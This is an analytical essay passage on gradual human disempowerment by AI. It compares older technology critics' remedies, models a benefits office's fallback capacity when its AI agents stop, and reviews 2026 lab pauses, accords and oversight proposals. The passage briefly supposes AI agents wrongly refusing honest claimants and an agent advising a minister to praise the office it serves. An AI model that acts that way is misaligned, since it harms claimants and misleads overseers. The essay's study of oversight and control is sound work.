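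Few of the remedies had any of these advantages. "Use smaller tools" and "walk out" offer no specific measure to vote on, and no parliament could have enacted Mumford's programme in a single vote. Among the trials, the Danish conference on gene technology most resembled the refusals, because it dealt with a research programme that parliament had not yet funded and could decline to fund. Opponents of a new freeway or reactor also have a specific project to stop, unlike advocates of a convivial society.

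But a refusal is easier partly because it changes so little. After the referendum, Austria's power companies still owned the grid and still decided what to build. They built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor, and connected it to the power lines already there.

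## The remedies applied to institutions run by AI

Austria's power companies lost the vote over Zwentendorf, but they still needed Austrians to run their stations and buy their electricity, which gave ordinary people some influence over them between votes. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this kind of influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that this could happen.

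### How influence could drain away

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, spend money and follow the rules, so they cannot treat people too badly for long. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

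In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for work. People usually have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Governments also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

The next premise is that AI could replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually take over the remaining tasks too. Everything else in the argument depends on this premise, which is still a forecast.

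They also argue that competition rewards firms for replacing people with AI. A firm whose managers approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets its systems decide. Employers pay social insurance for a clerk but not for a program. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, so a few years later they have nobody who can do it and have to automate.

The same thing can happen to a public office that has no rival. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution first comes to see human deliberation as a drawback because it is slower than the software. The institution hands over more decisions, its staff lose the ability to make them, and eventually nobody can challenge what the system does. This sequence is plausible, but some steps are weaker than others. The Norwegian doctors who gave up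 their AI software had not measurably lost skill, so staff may take many years to lose theirs, or it may not happen until a new generation takes over.

The last premise is that institutions will not reliably correct one another. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules. Even a well-meant correction may move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens no longer fund the government and it can threaten to stop their payments.

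Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence to two degrees. In the milder case, they live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in society's direction. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A remedy can therefore be worth having even if it only preserves people's ability to regain influence later.

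### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to the worry about disempowerment is that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, makes this objection and concludes that protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but they doubt that elections will decide much. Ministers may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Their main evidence that governments neglect people they do not need comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and often allow their citizens little say.

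Norway is a counterexample because it has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies typically spend more on public pensions than on schools, largely because pensioners vote. This suggests that voting gives people some power even when they do little paid work. The evidence is inconclusive, because pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and those workers expect to become pensioners.

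Another objection is that people will keep their power because they will own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to manufacturers. But landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, so ownership may at least slow the loss of power, though it doesn't help people who own no shares.

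*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because AI companies need chips, power stations, customers and public order, all of which mass unemployment could disrupt. But an interruption does not by itself restore anyone's influence. If an office has dismissed the people who knew its work, a crisis at its AI supplier leaves it without either the staff or the AI to do that work.

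Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system do what its user wants may not solve the problem, because each system can follow its instructions while the institution as a whole moves away from what people want. One agent does its job by closing claims quickly as instructed, and another does its job by advising the minister to praise the office for its speed.

### What each remedy relies on

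The table sorts the critics' remedies by the kind of leverage they gave people, meaning what made an institution take notice or what let people manage without it.

| Remedy | What it relies on | What remains if the institution no longer needs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Walking out (Mumford), refusal (Ellul) | Withheld labour or custom | A private choice with little effect on anyone else |
| Disconnecting a system to study it (Winner) | Understanding | The knowledge, if someone with authority will use it |
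| Democratic technics, convivial tools, appropriate technology | A working alternative | Most of it, while people can still get land, energy and materials |
| Limits on tools (Illich), lay panels (Sclove) | Public authority | All of it in law, and in practice as much as officials will enforce |

As AI takes over the work of institutions, strikes lose their force sooner than boycotts. Hollywood's writers won their contract in 2023 because the studios could not make new films without them. If software could write scripts that audiences liked as much, the same strike would mostly save the studios money. Boycotts weaken more slowly because firms will want household customers as long as households have money to spend. But boycotts have never worked against every institution, since someone claiming unemployment benefit, for example, cannot go to another government for it.

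Understanding a problem does not by itself force an institution to act. The members of the French climate convention understood their subject very well by the end, but President Macron went ahead with 5G despite their call for a moratorium. People with authority still need understanding to know what to use their authority on.

People with a working alternative depend much less on being needed. A family with a rainwater tank can drink whether or not the water company cares about them. An AI model that runs on its owner's computer is a similar alternative, with the limits described earlier. Alternatives still require resources. The Amish already struggle to afford farmland in their largest settlements, and in the worse case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, everyone would have the same difficulty because they would be bidding against AI-run businesses.

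Only public authority can stop a system that other people want to keep using. This remedy is also the one most undermined by the argument for gradual disempowerment, according to which governments listen to citizens largely because they need them, and AI could reduce that need. More direct voting may not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would leave the state more exposed to shifts in opinion that AI systems had helped to produce.

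This is a reason to use public authority while it is strong, especially to keep alternatives available. A parliament that still depends on its citizens can require offices to remain able to work without AI, but it may see no reason to do so once that dependence ends.

### When AI speaks for the citizen

Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests and work fast enough to keep up with automated institutions. Many people already use AI for part of this when they ask a chatbot about their rights, but having an AI represent someone raises different problems from getting information from it.

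The best evidence on information comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study looked for "situational disempowerment", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs or judgements that are not really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users tended to rate such conversations more highly, so a company that relied on user ratings could make the problem worse. The study does not count deference as a harm in itself, and a claimant who accepts correct advice about a deadline is not harmed.

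The same researchers expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams work faster, competition will spread their output even if it reflects the user's values less well. A charity whose advisers use AI to write 50 appeal letters a day will replace one whose advisers write five, even if its letters include less of what the claimants wanted to say.

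Representation can also change an institution in ways that no individual claimant intends. Suppose a benefits office refuses 400 claims a day and 20 of the claimants appeal. An official needs two hours for each appeal, so five officials working eight-hour days can hear them all. Now suppose each claimant has an AI agent that appeals at no cost. The office gets 400 appeals a day, which would take 100 officials. It has 40, so it will probably let AI hear the appeals too.

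Claimants may well be better off now, because many people with good cases never used to appeal. But one AI system writes the appeal and another rejects it, and nobody in the office reads either document. The office could restore some human review by having ten officials hear a random tenth of the appeals, about 40 a day. If it published how often they overturned the AI's decision, the public would have some idea whether its other decisions were sound.

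A claimant also needs to be able to read what her agent said for her and to dismiss the agent. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) notes that a fairly small number of firms increasingly control access to AI and may influence the answers and framings people see. The claimant's agent and the office's could easily run on the same company's model, which resembles the conflict of interest that would force a lawyer working for both sides to withdraw.

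An AI delegate can give a citizen information and a voice, which were two of the four features of a citizens' panel. It cannot oblige the office to reply or to change a decision, because those obligations still depend on law.

### Winner's maxims as questions

Winner preferred equipment that non-experts can understand and alter, and he considered a technology worse the more dependence it creates. He was thinking of power grids and factories, but an official, a journalist or a union can also ask whether non-experts can understand an AI system, whether they can alter it, and how much dependence it creates.

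Nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision by reading its model's weights, but an office that did not build the system can still test the reasons it gives. Suppose the system refuses a claim and gives a missing payslip as the reason. An official can add the payslip and resubmit the claim. If the system still refuses, the missing payslip was not the real reason, or at least not the only one.

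*Who can change what the system does, how long does it take, and whose permission do they need?* If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit from £6,000 to £8,000, the office should be able to apply the new limit on the day it takes effect. If it has to wait for the supplier, the supplier can delay the law. The question also applies to changes the supplier makes, since it may be able to update the model without asking the office.

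What would happen if the system were turned off tomorrow, and is that outcome getting worse each year? This is the easiest of the three questions to put a number on.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) explicitly rejects the conclusion that these questions mean people should go on doing everything by hand. It recommends letting AI remove a burden that teaches people nothing they need, and redesigning a task that does teach them something so that they can still learn from it. A benefits officer learns nothing from retyping addresses, but she does learn from deciding whether a claimant's account makes sense, and she will need that judgement if the system fails or she suspects it is wrong.

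That test is hard to apply because people in charge of a budget can describe almost any task as a burden. It also matters who keeps the skill. The same work warns that AI may increase the abilities of those who set up the system and approve exceptions while reducing the abilities of those who receive the finished service.

### A benefits office with its agents switched off

Kulveit and colleagues want measures of human influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. A single office can also measure its own fallback capacity, which is the share of normal work that people could do if the AI systems stopped.

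AI agents in a benefits office settle 2,000 claims a day. Its 40 staff can each settle 8 a day by hand, or 320 in total, which gives the office a fallback capacity of 16 per cent. If the agents stop, 1,680 claims are left waiting after one day and 8,400 after a working week. If the agents can then handle only new claims when they come back, the staff would need more than 26 working days to clear the week's backlog.

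Winner's method would be to test how well the staff can manage without the agents before the agents fail. One day a year, the office would hold back the agents' decisions while the staff settled as many claims as they could by hand. The agents would keep working, and the office would release their decisions that evening, so nobody would wait longer than a day for money.

Suppose six of the 40 staff are ill or on leave that day, and ten of the others joined after the agents arrived and have never settled a claim. The remaining 24 settle six claims each instead of eight, because they have to look up rules they used to know. That makes 144 claims, so the real fallback capacity is about 7 per cent. The staff may also discover that they can open some records only through the agents.

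The office also has 200 urgent claims a day from people with no money for food or rent. It had assumed that the staff could handle these in an emergency, but they could not. If the ten newer staff learn to settle six claims a day each, 34 people can settle 204. Four weeks of training would cost only £32,000, at £160 a day for each of the ten.

The drill also gives the office its first estimate of how often the agents are wrong, because it now has two decisions on each of the 144 claims. Suppose the decisions differ on 18 claims, and a senior official finds that the staff were wrong on eight and the agents on ten. If the 144 claims were typical, the agents make about 140 wrong decisions a day, though the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 250.

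Staff who know the date will revise for it. An unannounced drill would give a more honest number, with more risk of mistakes.

Parliament might go further and require a minimum fallback capacity of 40 per cent. The office would then need 100 staff who could settle claims by hand. In the table, each costs £40,000 a year, the agents cost £1 a claim, and the office settles 500,000 claims a year.

| | Staff | Total yearly cost | Cost per claim |
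|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 40 | £2.1 million | £4.20 |
| Minimum of 40 per cent | 100 | £4.5 million | £9.00 |
| All claims by hand | 250 | £10 million | £20.00 |

The minimum more than doubles the cost, though the office still spends less than half of what it would without AI. The extra staff could do other useful work, such as hearing appeals, which would reduce the real cost.

Suppose two contractors bid to run the office, and only one plans to keep the extra staff. The other charges less than half as much, and its results look the same in an ordinary year, so the government will probably choose it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* attributes this sort of choice to incentives that reward immediate gains over long-term resilience.

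Short-sightedness is only part of the explanation. If the agents fail for one week in every ten years, the 60 extra staff would settle 2,400 more claims in that week and cost £24 million over the ten years, or £10,000 per claim. Even a far-sighted buyer would refuse to pay that. If outages were the only danger, the sensible policy would be to keep enough staff for the urgent claims and accept a backlog for the rest.

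The better argument for fallback capacity is that an office which cannot do without its agents cannot bargain with their supplier. It has to accept a price rise, and it cannot switch the agents off when it suspects they are refusing honest claimants. A minimum of 40 per cent helps only a little, since 60 per cent of claims would still pile up. A second system from another supplier would help more, provided the office had tested it and the two suppliers did not rent the same model.

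The staff would then have to handle urgent claims by hand only until the second system was running. If an ordinary claim becomes urgent after a month, the office has about a month to change suppliers. That is enough time if the change takes two weeks, but not if it takes six months. A yearly drill should therefore include changing suppliers as well as working by hand.

Either precaution will last only if every bidder has to take it. A government can write that requirement into its contracts, and a benefits office has no foreign rivals that could take its claimants. Armies and exporters do face rivals that the government cannot bind, so the competition argument is much stronger for them. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. That seems too pessimistic for the many public services that have no rivals.

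### Who could stop what in 2026

In 2026 the companies that make the most capable AI models stopped or delayed some of their own work. Two of the older refusals are useful comparisons.

| Step | Who stopped what | For how long | Who judged the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish ban on house telephones, about 1910 | Church districts, for their own members | Until about the 1930s, when they allowed shared telephones outside the house | The districts |
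| Austrian referendum, 1978 | Voters, one finished reactor | For good | Nobody had to |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI, training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic, the start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after a security incident involving one of its research models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted after its own tests and repairs. It restarted on 1 October, but the public learned of this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they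 had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that the industry must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

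Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, makes the obvious criticism that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, which Anthropic defines. The best outside evidence for the voluntary pause is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which mentioned a delay. The writer believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

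Neither company withdrew anything the public was using. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models in September and again in November, before the delay became news. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) sees this as an advantage, since developers could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could keep the chatbots they have. The Austrian vote was easier for the same reason. But hospitals and benefits offices therefore learned nothing from the pauses about how far they depend on AI.

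OpenAI itself could have learned more, because it also stopped using its most capable models internally. That is fairly close to what Winner proposed, but the company's account of the pause was about security and did not cover how its staff had managed without the models.

Both companies say that acting alone is hard to sustain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. The same argument is written into OpenAI's safety framework, which, as 80,000 Hours points out, has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

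Employees of AI companies have a kind of leverage that most people may lose. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter does not stop any work, and its signatories did not threaten to strike or resign, but companies compete hard for such people. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new recruits told rival firms they had chosen Anthropic for some safety practice, those firms became much more interested in it. This is a mild form of withholding labour, and by his account it works. It may not work for long, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to the letter.

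The US government has mostly relied on AI companies' agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six of the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

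By 3 December the accord had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. These steps may produce useful information, but each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published steps gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model or decide when training may restart. The board of the old Office of Technology Assessment could not stop anything either, but its members answered to voters.

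Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see more than an auditor does, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says that the evaluators are not getting the full employee access that the companies had promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would audit the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and what would happen to a company whose report was bad.

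Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work within the companies. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to control the pace of the whole industry. Tech Trenches reports that his plan would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would answer the complaint that each company decides for itself when to restart, if the government could check the dates.

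OpenAI's proposal is closer to Illich's upper limits on tools. It would cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures. It also says that society must decide how far AI should go. Illich would have agreed, but he would also have noticed that OpenAI was supplying the scale. A legislature could adopt that scale and still set the limit itself, as it does with speed limits.
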